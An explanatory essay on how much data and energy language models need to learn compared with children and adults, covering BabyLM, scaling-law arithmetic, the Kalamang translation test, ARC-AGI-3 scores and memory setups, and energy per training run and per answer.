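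The 2026 tests also measure whether a model learns words in the same order as children. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports evidence that it does not. In the 100-million-word track, the order in which the organisers' left-to-right baseline learns words has a significantly negative correlation with children's order. The paper's own 18-layer model beats that baseline on seven of the nine tests, but its order has no reliable correlation with children's.

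### The genome and the senses

In June 2026 a public debate began over the gap in data efficiency between people and models. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that models have gained their abilities mainly from more and better data and have hardly become better at learning from it. He then responds to the usual excuses for the models.

One explanation for why language models need more words than children is that hundreds of millions of years of evolution pretrained the child's brain, so the words heard in one lifetime are only fine-tuning. Patel replies that the human genome is too small to hold a trained network. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, with 1 to 2% of it coding for proteins, while the parameters of a frontier model take up terabytes. The genome is even smaller than he says, because each of its 3 billion letters has four possible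 values and so carries 2 bits, which makes 6 billion bits or 0.75 gigabytes. Based on excess description length, a model retains up to an estimated 390 to 710 billion bits from pretraining on 15 trillion tokens, 65 to 120 times as much as the whole genome could store.

So evolution cannot have supplied the knowledge itself. Patel thinks it supplied good settings and goals for the learning process, and that the brain does the equivalent of training its parameters during life. This is plausible, but it partly supports the opposing view, because a compact rule about what to pay attention to can greatly reduce the data a learner needs.

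Another proposed explanation for why children need fewer words than language models is that children also see, hear and touch. Whether this sensory data makes up the difference depends heavily on the unit. Patel converts all of a person's sensory experience by adulthood into tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, still far fewer than in a frontier corpus. Counted in bits, however, vision alone provides more data. Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. Over the 200 million seconds that a child is awake before age 12, that makes 2 × 10^15 bits, about 20 times the information in 36 trillion tokens at 3 bits each. But one second of vision is nearly the same as the next, and nobody has a good estimate of how much information remains once the repetition is removed.

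Patel's better argument, which doesn't depend on the choice of units, is that people born blind or deaf miss most of this stream and are as intelligent as everyone else. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain's learning algorithms, makes the same point and extends it to deafblind people. He roughly estimates that more than 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain is visual, so if the volume of sensory data explained human intelligence, blind people should have a huge handicap. They have none outside tasks that need sight. He adds that anyone who counts a child's vision should also count the images that frontier models train on.

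Training small models on images as well as text has not helped so far. Choshen and colleagues dropped BabyLM's track for text with images because too few teams entered and no entry had beaten the organisers' baselines. This is weak evidence about how children learn language, since the models were trained on still pictures with captions, and a separate vision network with fixed parameters processed the pictures.

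### How much data more parameters could replace

Patel uses the scaling law to show that the brain's size can explain only a small part of why it learns from far fewer words than a language model does. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, while Patel guesses that frontier models have about 5 trillion parameters, and larger models need less data to reach the same loss.

Training takes computation in proportion to N × D, the number of parameters times the number of tokens. The best way to spend a fixed amount is to choose N and D so that the two penalties in the formula, A/N^a and B/D^b, have the smallest possible sum. At that point a slight shift from data to parameters changes nothing, which requires

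a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The size penalty is then b/a times the data penalty, and their sum is (1 + b/a) × B/D^b. Now let the number of parameters grow without limit. The size penalty disappears, and the data penalty can rise to take up the whole sum before the loss gets any worse than it was. If D' is the smaller amount of data that produces this higher penalty, then

D/D' = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

With the 2022 Chinchilla exponents, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, this is 1.82 to the power 3.57, or about 8.5, which Patel rounds to 10. The corrected exponents from Besiroglu and colleagues give 7.1, and the exponents that Videau and colleagues fitted to their own runs give 8.1. The result does not depend on the constants A and B or on the size of the model.

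Adding parameters saves more text when a model was trained on more text than the rule recommends for its size. Developers often train a small model on far more text than that because a small model costs less to run. Olmo 3 32B was trained on 172 tokens per parameter, while the rule recommends about 20. With the corrected constants, its size penalty is 0.107 and its data penalty is 0.046, so with unlimited parameters it could reach the same loss on a 27th of the text. That would still be thousands of times as many words as a child hears.

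The extrapolation is the weak point, because nobody has fitted the formula anywhere near a child's ratio of parameters to words. If a synapse counts as one parameter, a 12-year-old has about 1 to 4 million parameters for every word heard, roughly 20 to 60 million times the ratio in Chinchilla. The essayist Gwern thinks that networks behave differently in that range. His *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) proposes training networks of several trillion parameters for relatively few steps, at very high learning rates, on small and carefully filtered collections of text. He expects such a network to perform poorly until late in training and then to generalise the way people do, while remembering little of its training text. He rates the idea "unlikely" to be right, and testing it would be very expensive.

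### What people know before they start

However, the most striking comparisons are between an experienced person and an untrained network. A teenager learns to drive in 20 to 30 hours, but has already spent 16 years learning how objects move and how other people behave.

In 2018, Dubey and colleagues used a simple platform game to measure how much such knowledge helps people. Players finished the original version in under two minutes. The researchers then changed the game to hide cues that players rely on. They drew keys, ladders and monsters as plain blocks, textured the background so that nobody could see which surfaces would bear weight, made things with the same function look different, or rotated the game so that gravity pulled sideways. Each change slowed the players. When the researchers masked the main visual cues about objects together, players took more than 20 minutes, moved about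 almost at random and fell back on memorising sequences of moves. A reinforcement learning program, tested on a smaller game of the same kind, did about as well with ladders and monsters disguised as with the original graphics, because it had no prior knowledge of these objects.

Prior knowledge therefore made players at least ten times faster in this game. Even in the hardest version, they kept a good deal of that knowledge, such as that objects persist and that one thing causes another. The experiment supports the claim that much of human speed comes from what people already know, but it does not show where they got that knowledge or how much data they needed to acquire it.

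Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare a person's 30 hours of driving practice with the data of a company such as Waymo. He proposes a fairer test, which nobody has run. Any existing learning algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then get 30 hours at the wheel. He says that no known algorithm would then drive like a person, because if one could, somebody would already have used it instead of doing the far harder work the companies have done. Defenders of current methods answer that a network able to do this would be too large for a car's computer, though they accept that some pieces are still missing.

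Byrnes also objects to comparing repeated passes over the training data to human replay. A person replaying a memory or a chess game in their head pays little attention to the world, so replay takes the place of new experience instead of adding to it. This is an argument against the ten passes that BabyLM allows.

### Practice per skill after pretraining

Patel also makes an argument that does not depend on the comparison with children. If pretraining only made up for evolution and upbringing, a pretrained model should learn a new skill about as quickly as an educated adult. Instead, he says, AI companies hire hundreds of specialists for each skill to write sample solutions and marking schemes, and in reinforcement learning the model makes hundreds to thousands of attempts at a problem that a student would try once or twice.

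Published runs suggest fewer attempts per problem. Olmo 3.1 Think made 2.36 million attempts at 104,869 tasks, or about 23 each. DeepSeek's R1-Zero made between 26 and 66 each, depending on which count of its questions is right. A pupil who solves ten problems every school day for twelve years gets through about 23,000, so Olmo made about 100 times as many attempts and R1-Zero about 230 times as many. Both models reached competition level, which few pupils do, but they had also been trained on a great many worked solutions in pretraining.

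Patel's argument is strongest for learning new facts. Llama 3 8B trained on text 700 times as long as the 265 articles and still answered only 56% of the questions about them correctly. A person would read each article once, but would also have forgotten a lot after reading all 265.

When the base model already has an ability, fine-tuning is as quick as any human learning. Patel, who describes hundreds of experts per skill, also confuses what a model needs with what companies choose to buy. Companies keep paying for data long after the first gains because they want a model that does a job reliably for millions of customers. Patel thinks the waste matters little commercially, since a skill learned once is used in billions of sessions.

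### Which comparison is fair

Dividing the size of a frontier model's training corpus by the number of words a child hears is a fair test only of how well the learning algorithm works when it starts with no knowledge of the world. Even then, the ratio is inflated, because trillions of tokens teach a model law, medicine, programming and dozens of languages, a combination no person knows. Comparing one ability at a time is more informative. After training on 100 million words, some models score within a few points of a person on ordinary English grammar. Models need 20 to 150 times as many words as a child hears before they can learn from a prompt. Within the range tested, more text has not improved answers to questions such as the one about the smiling boy, which suggests that something other than quantity is missing.

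Fine-tuning a model is better compared with an adult learning a new skill, since both build on broad earlier learning. In this comparison, the gap in data between model and human ranges from almost nothing, when fine-tuning brings out an ability the model already has, to several hundredfold, when it has to teach facts or build up competition mathematics by trial and error. Comparing 1,000 fine-tuning examples with a child's whole upbringing, or 20 hours of driving lessons with training a driving network from scratch, is misleading because it counts earlier learning on only one side.

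### Learning from less text in 2026

Several groups are trying to reduce the text that pretraining needs. Lee and colleagues first trained a model on about 160 million tokens of patterns from simple grid simulations, each with its own hidden rule, which the model had to infer from what it had just seen. Afterwards it learned from ordinary text about 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast, and this worked better than a warm-up on ten times as much web text. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) describes doing more computation on each word, which BabyLM's rules allow because they limit the number of passes over the text but not the amount of computation. Gains of this size are useful to developers, but they are tiny compared with a hundred-thousand-fold gap.

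In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) limited the content of the training text instead of the amount. They filtered 88 billion tokens of educational web pages down to what American schools teach by the age of about 11, and trained models with up to 5 billion parameters on them. Larger models, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and examples in the prompt all improved performance on primary-school material but gave at most slight gains on problems beyond it, whereas a child who finishes primary school goes on to learn algebra from a textbook and a teacher. The collection is about 800 times what a child of that age has heard, even at the highest estimate, though Li and colleagues were not trying to make it small.

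The closest imitation of a child so far uses sound instead of text. Uri Hasson of Princeton University and colleagues published it in *Science* in autumn 2026, and *Neural network trained on audio recordings of a thousand days of infants' language environment* (Kuznetsova-Fantoni, 2026) describes it in the Russian magazine N + 1. Recordings from eight families covered the speech around their babies during the first thousand days. The researchers built a separate model for each child, which started with no knowledge of language, and trained it on that child's recordings in day order. One part of the model cut the sound into 20-millisecond slices, and another learned to predict what came next. At the end of each simulated day, the model went over that day's recordings again to imitate what sleep does for memory.

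The models needed about one simulated year to learn to recognise the sounds of English. They then learned several thousand words, along almost the same growth curve as real children. At Gilkerson's rates, a thousand days contain only 5 to 19 million words. Models that received part of the recordings learned far fewer words, probably because a word has to occur many times before a model learns it. Models without the nightly repetition did poorly even when they received a lot of speech during the day. Vocabulary is one of the easier things a child learns, and the experiment does not show whether such a model would ever ask a question correctly. Hasson's group plans to add gestures and facial expressions next.

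## People and models given the same unfamiliar material

Although a person and a model can't have the same prior experience, researchers can give them the same new material and compare what they do with it. Two tests come close to this. In one, a person and several models learned to translate Kalamang, a language with almost no text online. In the other, ARC-AGI-3, people and models play games that come without instructions. The models mostly learn in context, from the text they are given.

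### Kalamang from one grammar book

Kalamang is a language of eastern Indonesia with fewer than 200 speakers. The linguist Eline Visser documented it in a dictionary and a 500-page grammar, and in 2023 Tanzer and colleagues used her work to test language models. They gave the models the grammar, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences, then asked them to translate new ones. One person who did not speak Kalamang learned from the same materials.

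The translations were scored by chrF, which measures how many short runs of characters a translation shares with a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. The best model scores were 44.7 from Kalamang into English and 45.8 from English into Kalamang, compared with 51.6 and 57.0 for the person. In 2024 Google put the whole book into a single prompt for Gemini 1.5 Pro and reported that the model translated English into Kalamang about as well as the person had.

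Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, list several weaknesses in these comparisons. Each translation direction had only 50 test sentences, all short and easy. The human translator may have learned from the test sentences while translating them. In Google's study, the translator also graded both their own translations and the model's, without being fluent in the language.

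### Which part of the book did the work

Aycock and colleagues separated the grammar's explanations from its example sentences and word pairs, which come with English translations. They gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper version of Google's model. Their scores use chrF++, which also counts shared runs of words, so they cannot be compared with the 2023 figures.

| Material in the prompt | Tokens | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
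|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Example sentences and word pairs only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Example sentences, word list and 400 more sentences | 29,400 | 40.7 | 46.6 |
| Whole book, word list and 400 more sentences | 113,400 | 43.7 | 46.1 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the examples. Adding the explanations raised the score for translation into Kalamang by 3.6 points but did not raise the score for translation into English. Aycock and colleagues could predict a prompt's score from the share of the test sentences' words that appeared in it, and they found that the explanations had no significant effect beyond adding words. Results were similar for Nepali and Guarani, which were already in the models' training data.

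Gemini learned little Kalamang grammar from the book. When Aycock and colleagues asked it to tell a real sentence from a copy with two neighbouring words swapped, the book improved its accuracy by only about seven points. In English it got every such pair right. Aycock and colleagues tentatively suggest that people learn differently, because studies of teaching find that people learn to solve problems faster from explained examples than from discovery alone. But they tested no people, and the person in the 2023 test had the whole book, so these scores don't show how much a human learner would lose without the explanations.

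The models probably had little prior knowledge of Kalamang. Without any material, Gemini scored 11.0 when translating into Kalamang, below the 18.9 that Aycock and colleagues got by looking up each word in the dictionary. A repeat with a current model would be harder to interpret, because Visser's dictionary and grammar have been public since 2020 and 2022, and the model may have been trained on both.

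### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 avoids the problem of published material by keeping most of its games secret. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by AI researcher François Chollet, released it in March 2026. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games: 25 public ones, 55 for testing commercial models and 55 for a competition. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, which the player changes with a few keys or by clicking a cell. Players are told only that this is a game and that the goal is to win, so they have to work out what the keys do and what counts as winning.

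The games contain no letters, numbers or cultural signs such as green for "go". They rely on what psychologists call core knowledge, for example that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. Each game has several levels. The first is easy enough to serve as a lesson, and later ones require the player to combine what they have learned.

The score counts actions, meaning moves that affect the game, and compares them with a human baseline. For each level, the baseline is the number of actions taken by the median player among the first-time players who completed it. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, a model's score for a level it completes is

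level score = (baseline actions / model's actions)²

with a cap of 1.15, so that one lucky shortcut cannot dominate. The game score is an average in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on.

Suppose a game has five levels and the baseline is 10 actions for each. A model completes the first three levels in 10 actions each, takes 20 on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its level scores are 1, 1, 1, (10/20)² = 0.25 and 0, and its game score is

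(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / 15 = 7/15 = 47%

It could not score more than 10/15, or 67%, without finishing the last level, however well it played the first four. The final score is the average over all games.

Because of the squaring, a model that uses many more actions than people do scores very little. The foundation stops a model after five times the human number of actions on a level, and a level completed at that limit earns 4%. A model that completed only the first level of every five-level game, in about four times the human number of actions, would score 0.4%. The best models scored roughly that in March 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.4% and GPT-5.4 at 0.2%.

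### What 100% means for people

The foundation compared these scores with a human figure of 100%. It kept a game only if at least two of about ten testers finished it, so the figure means that some people can solve each game, not that a typical person finishes them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that testers succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts at the public games, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game solved it, but only 2 of 14 solved the hardest.

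OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. The baseline is the median player among those who succeeded, and on a late level of a hard game that group may be two or three people.

### From under 1% to 100%

Scores barely moved in the spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Scores then rose very quickly. The table gives scores on the 55 games reserved for commercial models. In the standard setup, which is the same for every company's model, the model decides which notes to carry from one move to the next. The other setup uses the memory features that the model's developer built.

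| Model | Date (2026) | Standard setup | Developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on the foundation's results of 4 December. ARC Prize's running list, *Results*, has a single figure per model, with no setup specified. Its 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 is well above that model's standard score, so it must come from the developer's setup. The 30.2% score for Opus 5 is from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

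The best model therefore scores 81% or 100%, depending on the memory method used. Both scores are far above the 48% that OpenAI estimated for the average tester, although that estimate is for the public games.

ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra with OpenAI's memory features needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once a model understood how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient, because it thought a model able to solve a game would still need far more exploration.

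### Memory between moves

OpenAI investigated the gap between the setups after GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored 7.8%. The official setup at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from the record of moves and some brief notes. The setup also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Each frame takes 4,096 characters, one per cell, so the model could see at most about the last 40 frames.

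OpenAI changed two settings. It kept the model's reasoning from one action to the next, and when the record grew too long, it had the model summarise the record instead of cutting off the beginning. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens.

ARC Prize defended its standard setup as the only way to compare models from different companies on equal terms. The Decoder reports that the two sides also disagreed about whether the official test ran OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Claude's interface had. The developer's memory features still look like the better choice for comparing models with people, because a human player does not forget their reasoning after each key press and neither setting contains any information about the games. The foundation now reports both scores.

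The model still has an advantage over the testers because it could take notes, and they had no paper to write on. Astra's notes recorded positions, rules and plans in a shorthand it invented. One entry, for example, assigns "rotate" to the coordinates of the button that rotates a piece. The testers had to keep such details in memory.

### Practice on similar games

If developers trained their models on thousands of similar games, a high score would be weaker evidence that the models learn quickly. The foundation found signs of such training with its two earlier tests, which were puzzles about coloured grids. Google's Gemini 3 received the puzzles as grids of numbers, without the test's name or a key matching numbers to colours. Yet it named the right colours in its reasoning, so puzzles of this kind must have been common in its training data.

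The foundation made ARC-AGI-3's secret games different in kind from the public ones. It considered two games too alike if one program could solve both while being less than half as long as two separate programs.

These precautions prevent a model from memorising a particular game. They do less to prevent general practice, because a company can have a model generate and play many games with hidden rules, and an outside tester cannot see the training data. Specialised preparation does help. Tufa Labs won the foundation's 2026 competition with 72.56%, using a system that ran without access to any commercial model. A team at Duke University used software written for games of this type to raise Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the same software left the score at 0% on another game.

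ARC Prize compares scores on its public and secret games to look for signs of leakage, but its documents contradict each other about which set is harder. The 2026 paper describes the secret games as significantly more difficult, while the testing policy describes them as easier. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores in the official setup, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the secret ones, are consistent with the paper's description. The comparison can't work well as a check for leakage until ARC Prize resolves the contradiction.

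So the rise from 0.5% to 100% in eight months probably reflects both better learning within a game and better preparation for games in general, but nobody outside the companies can work out how much each contributed. The human testers were also prepared, since they were adults who had spent decades handling objects, and most had presumably played a video game.

### How far the games suit people

Prior knowledge made people at least ten times faster at the platform game that Dubey and colleagues disguised. ARC-AGI-3 removes some of that help, since it has no keys or ladders to recognise, but its designers deliberately kept the core knowledge. The foundation also tested 414 candidate games on nearly 500 people and revised or dropped those that fewer than two testers could finish. A game in which human assumptions misled everyone would not have passed, so the selection favours people, which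 makes the models' lead in actions more impressive.

People also see a picture, while a model receives each frame as thousands of symbols. The foundation thinks this did not hold the early models back, because they could solve some games from the same symbols when given the right software.

The people also benefited from practice across games. Testers attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session, so by the ninth they had learned a good deal about how such games tend to work. A model's notes and reasoning cover only one game, so it gets no such help from the games it has just played.

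### Computation that the score leaves out

Only moves count as actions. A model can reason for any length of time before each move, whereas a human tester had to finish a game within half an hour. The score therefore measures how much experience a player needs, which is data efficiency in the sense used for fine-tuning, without counting the computation used.

GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. In the standard setup, Astra cost about $475 a game and did worse. These are retail prices that include the developer's profit, so they only roughly indicate the computation used. Some games take hundreds of moves, and $340 for a 500-move game is about 70 cents a move. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game attempted, plus $5 for each game solved.

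Astra sometimes cost less to run with more reasoning. In the standard setup, it scored 35.2% for about $50,000 with reasoning off and 62.7% for about $26,000 at the highest setting. With OpenAI's memory features, it scored 96.7% even with reasoning off. That setting should leave little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain probably came from keeping a fuller record of the game.

The Kalamang translation test also used more computation to make up for having less data. To translate 100 sentences with the whole grammar book in each prompt, Gemini had to process about 10 million tokens, unless the server stored the processed book between requests.

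### In-context learning as the counterpart of quick human learning

A person's quick learning can reasonably be compared with in-context learning instead of with training. An adult learning a card game already understands turns, suits and winning, and a pretrained model given an unfamiliar notation or a set of frames from a game also has general concepts. In both cases, the new material only shows which concepts apply. Fine-tuning has no equally obvious counterpart in how a person learns a game in an evening.

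Astra worked out unfamiliar games in half as many moves as the median successful player. For Kalamang, as in some of the experiments with invented facts, putting the material in the prompt worked better than fine-tuning on it. When Aycock and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini on the book's example sentences, it scored 6 to 12 points lower than the same model with the same sentences in its prompt.

### Learning that ends with the session

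The opposing view is that people keep what they learn. Astra's parameters don't change over the 55 games, so if it played the first game again without its notes, it would have to work out the rules again, whereas a human tester who came back a week later would probably remember them. The person who studied Kalamang could go on to read a story in it, notice new words and build on them for years, while the model needs the book again for every conversation.

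A model cannot become an expert by reading material in its prompt, because its parameters don't change. The prompt can hold only a limited amount of text, and summaries lose detail. People become experts over thousands of sessions, each building on what they learned before.

Defenders of in-context learning can answer that a model's memory can be stored outside its parameters. Astra's notes are text, which a developer could save and give back to it the next time. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won the competition's prize for papers by giving a model a complete record of what it had seen and done, which it could search with code. A searchable record of every game would outlast the session, but it would work best for games the model had already played and might do little to make it quicker at new ones.

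Models can also learn lastingly, and for Kalamang this took little compute. Aycock and colleagues fine-tuned NLLB, a translation model with 1.3 billion parameters, on the book's example sentences in one hour on one GPU. It scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, against 34.4 for Gemini with the whole book in its prompt, and it no longer needs the book. It did worse into English, scoring 28.6 against Gemini's 34.4. NLLB was also built only to translate, so it cannot answer questions about Kalamang verbs.

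Neither test measures how much of the learning lasts. ARC Prize counts only a player's first run at a game, to measure learning rather than memory, and the Kalamang test ended with the last translation. Researchers could measure retention by retesting the same people and model on the same games after a month and counting their actions. They could also have each player play all 55 games in one sequence, keeping whatever it can from each game, and see whether the later games take fewer actions than the earlier ones.

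## The electricity used to train a model and the food used to raise a person

People and models also use very different amounts of energy to learn. In February 2026, an interviewer at the India AI Impact Summit asked Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, about AI's electricity use. Altman replied that training a person also takes a lot of energy, counting 20 years of life, the food eaten in that time, and the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived. He added that the fair comparison is between the energy a person uses to answer a question and the energy a trained model uses, and that AI has "probably" caught up on this measure (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage*).

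### Twenty years of food

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, according to *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), and a whole adult body on about 100, or roughly 2,000 kilocalories a day. Over 20 years, or 175,000 hours, a brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours and a body about 17.5. The second figure is a little high because small children eat less. Ai2 used about 1,440 megawatt-hours on all the stages of Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, as much energy as 82 people get from food in 20 years. Pretraining Llama 3.1 405B took as much energy as 2,100 people get from food over the same period, and training Grok 4 took as much as at least 23,000 people get.

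These ratios depend heavily on what one counts. By a common estimate, Americans burn around seven units of fuel to grow, process, transport and cook each unit of food energy they eat. A gas power station burns about two units of fuel for each unit of electricity. If both are measured in fuel, Llama's pretraining used as much energy as 20 years of food for 600 people, instead of 2,100.

Raising a person takes energy for more than food, since people also heat houses and drive cars. Ostrovsky's guide for Epoch AI, *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026), compares the energy used to train Grok 4 with a year's energy use in a town of 4,000 Americans. The comparison works only if it covers all the energy Americans use, including fuel and industry, at about 80 megawatt-hours a person each year. That gives 320 gigawatt-hours, while the town's household electricity would come to only about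 17. Since 4,000 people for one year is equivalent to 200 people for 20 years, training Grok 4 took about as much energy as raising 200 Americans to age 20, or as the food alone for 23,000. According to *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, efficiency figures can be compared only when both sides state what they include, and Altman's remark illustrates why.

### Who should pay for childhood and evolution

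People don't raise children to have questions answered, and a child would eat the same food whether or not they grew up to answer any. Altman's comparison nevertheless counts that food as energy used to produce answers. The electricity used for training is different because a developer can save it by cancelling the run.

The ability to copy a trained model supports Altman's argument. A developer can run the model on thousands of machines at once, and each copy needs only a file transfer, whereas each new human expert needs another 20 years of food. If a person answered one question every ten minutes for 1,800 hours a year over a 40-year career, they would give 432,000 answers. Dividing the 17.5 megawatt-hours of food energy used to raise them by that number gives 40 watt-hours per answer. If Llama 3.1 405B gave 100 billion answers, its pretraining would have used 0.37 watt-hours per answer.

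The appeal to evolution fails because models also benefit from evolution, through training text written by people who had evolved, eaten and gone to school. Llama's 15.6 trillion training tokens are about 11.7 trillion words. If people wrote 1,000 words an hour, using 100 watts of food energy, the writing took about 1,200 gigawatt-hours, some 30 times the electricity of the pretraining run. The true figure is probably lower, because programs wrote some of the text and much of it is duplicated. People also wrote for their own reasons, so counting their food toward Llama's training is about as odd as counting the food a person ate in childhood toward an answer they give as an adult. But if one is counted, the other should be too.

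Published replies to Altman's remarks were mostly about tone. Futurism, a technology news site, called them tone-deaf and wrote that AI leaders sound as if they have contempt for people. Complex wrote that the claim to have caught up "appears to be untrue" and noted that he gave no citation. But the published figures support the claim for many kinds of question.

### Energy per answer, for a model and for a person

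In a June 2025 blog post, Altman put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours. Hugging Face's *What kind of environmental impacts are AI companies disclosing?* gave the disclosure a D because he didn't explain his method or define an average query. Better documented estimates have since been close to his figure. Google measured 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt to its Gemini apps, and *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, by Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, estimated a median of 0.31 watt-hours for large models.

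The newest collection of such figures is *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of 134 estimates from 13 sources. Much of the disagreement between them comes from what each source counts. Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours falls to 0.10 if it counts only the chips actively working on the prompt and leaves out the rest of the server, idle machines and cooling. Bahi multiplies any estimate that covers only the chips by 1.72, and any that covers the server but not the building by 1.13. The database then uses the median of the estimates that fit each task. For a short chat answer, the median is 0.34 watt-hours, with a range from 0.16 to 0.99.

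The table converts his figures into the time for which the same energy would run a person.

| Task | Electricity (Wh) | Runs a 20-watt brain for | Runs a 100-watt body for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 1 minute | 12 seconds |
| Question about a long document | 2.9 | 9 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 | 14 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Task given to a coding agent | 150 | 7.5 hours | 1.5 hours |

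A person who takes ten minutes to write a short answer uses 3.3 watt-hours in the brain and 17 in the whole body, which is 10 to 50 times what the chatbot uses, so Altman is right about that kind of question. When a person can answer from memory in two seconds, the brain uses about a thirtieth of the chatbot's energy.

The lower rows are less certain than the top one. Nine of the ten estimates behind the reasoning figure come from a single modelling study. The agent figure rests on a few analysts' own logs, including those the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather describes in Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*. In eight weeks he typed 1,138 prompts into Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which led to more than 14,000 calls to the model and 3.2 billion processed tokens. About 96% of those tokens were earlier context that the agent reread at every step. Hausfather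 estimates the total at 170 kilowatt-hours, with a range of 70 to 330, or about 150 watt-hours a prompt. That is 3 kilowatt-hours on an average day, compared with 2.4 for his body at 100 watts.

People eat whether or not they use a chatbot, which limits all these comparisons. Hard thinking raises the brain's energy use by only about 5%, and someone who waits for a chatbot uses nearly as much food energy as someone who writes the answer. The chatbot's electricity is therefore added to the food energy, and it saves energy only if it lets a person switch something off. A laptop draws about 50 watts, so ten minutes of writing on one takes about 8 watt-hours, about 25 times the electricity of a short answer. That saving disappears if the writer keeps using the laptop for those ten minutes.

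### What learning costs a brain

A training run has a start and an end, so its electricity use can be measured. The energy a brain uses for learning is harder to separate out, because the brain learns and acts on the same 20 watts.

The most direct evidence that forming memories uses up the body's resources comes from fruit flies. In 2005 Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki trained flies to form long-term memories, which require the brain to make new protein, and found that these flies coped less well without water. Forming a weaker type of memory that needs no new protein did not have this effect. Pierre-Yves Plaçais and Thomas Preat reported in 2013 that starving flies stop forming these protein-dependent memories, and that flies made to form them anyway died sooner.

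Some of the energy a person uses to learn may go to changing the connections between neurons too often. Ho Ling Li and Mark van Rossum calculated in 2020 that a network would use many times more energy if it made every small change permanent immediately than if it first held changes in a temporary, low-energy form and made only the net result permanent. Their result comes from a mathematical model, and nobody has a figure in joules for the energy a person uses to learn a fact.

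The 3.5 megawatt-hours are therefore only an upper limit on what a brain spends on learning in 20 years, but they allow a rough comparison with pretraining. If a person hears or reads 200 million words by adulthood, as Patel assumes, the brain uses about 63 joules per word, which also covers seeing, moving and sleeping. Pretraining Olmo took about 1 joule per word. The brain thus uses some 60 times as much energy per word, but Olmo needed 20,000 times as many words, so its pretraining took about 340 times as much energy overall. *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain* (2026) describes how the brain saves energy through short wiring and signals that tolerate noise, but on these figures people use less energy than Olmo because they learn from far fewer words.

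### When inference overtakes training

A model's training energy has to be spread over the answers it gives. If P is the energy of pretraining, F that of fine-tuning and R that of the research behind them, and I is the energy of producing one answer, then after n answers

energy per answer = (P + F + R)/n + I

Inference overtakes everything that came before it once n exceeds (P + F + R)/I.

Pretraining Olmo 3.1 Think 32B used 1,246 megawatt-hours, and fine-tuning, including reinforcement learning, used 191. Experiments would add about 700 if Ai2 used the same share of energy on them as it did for earlier models, for a total of 2,137 megawatt-hours. At 0.34 watt-hours per short answer, the model would have to give 6.3 billion answers before inference had used as much. Development energy would come to 21 watt-hours per answer after 100 million answers and 0.02 after 100 billion.

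| Development energy included | Total (GWh) | Short chat answers | Reasoning answers | Agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, with research | 2.1 | 6.3 billion | 450 million | 14 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B, pretraining only | 37 | 110 billion | 7.9 billion | 250 million |
| Grok 4, final run only | 410 | 1.2 trillion | 87 billion | 2.7 billion |
| Grok 4, with research at ten times the final run | 4,100 | 12 trillion | 870 billion | 27 billion |

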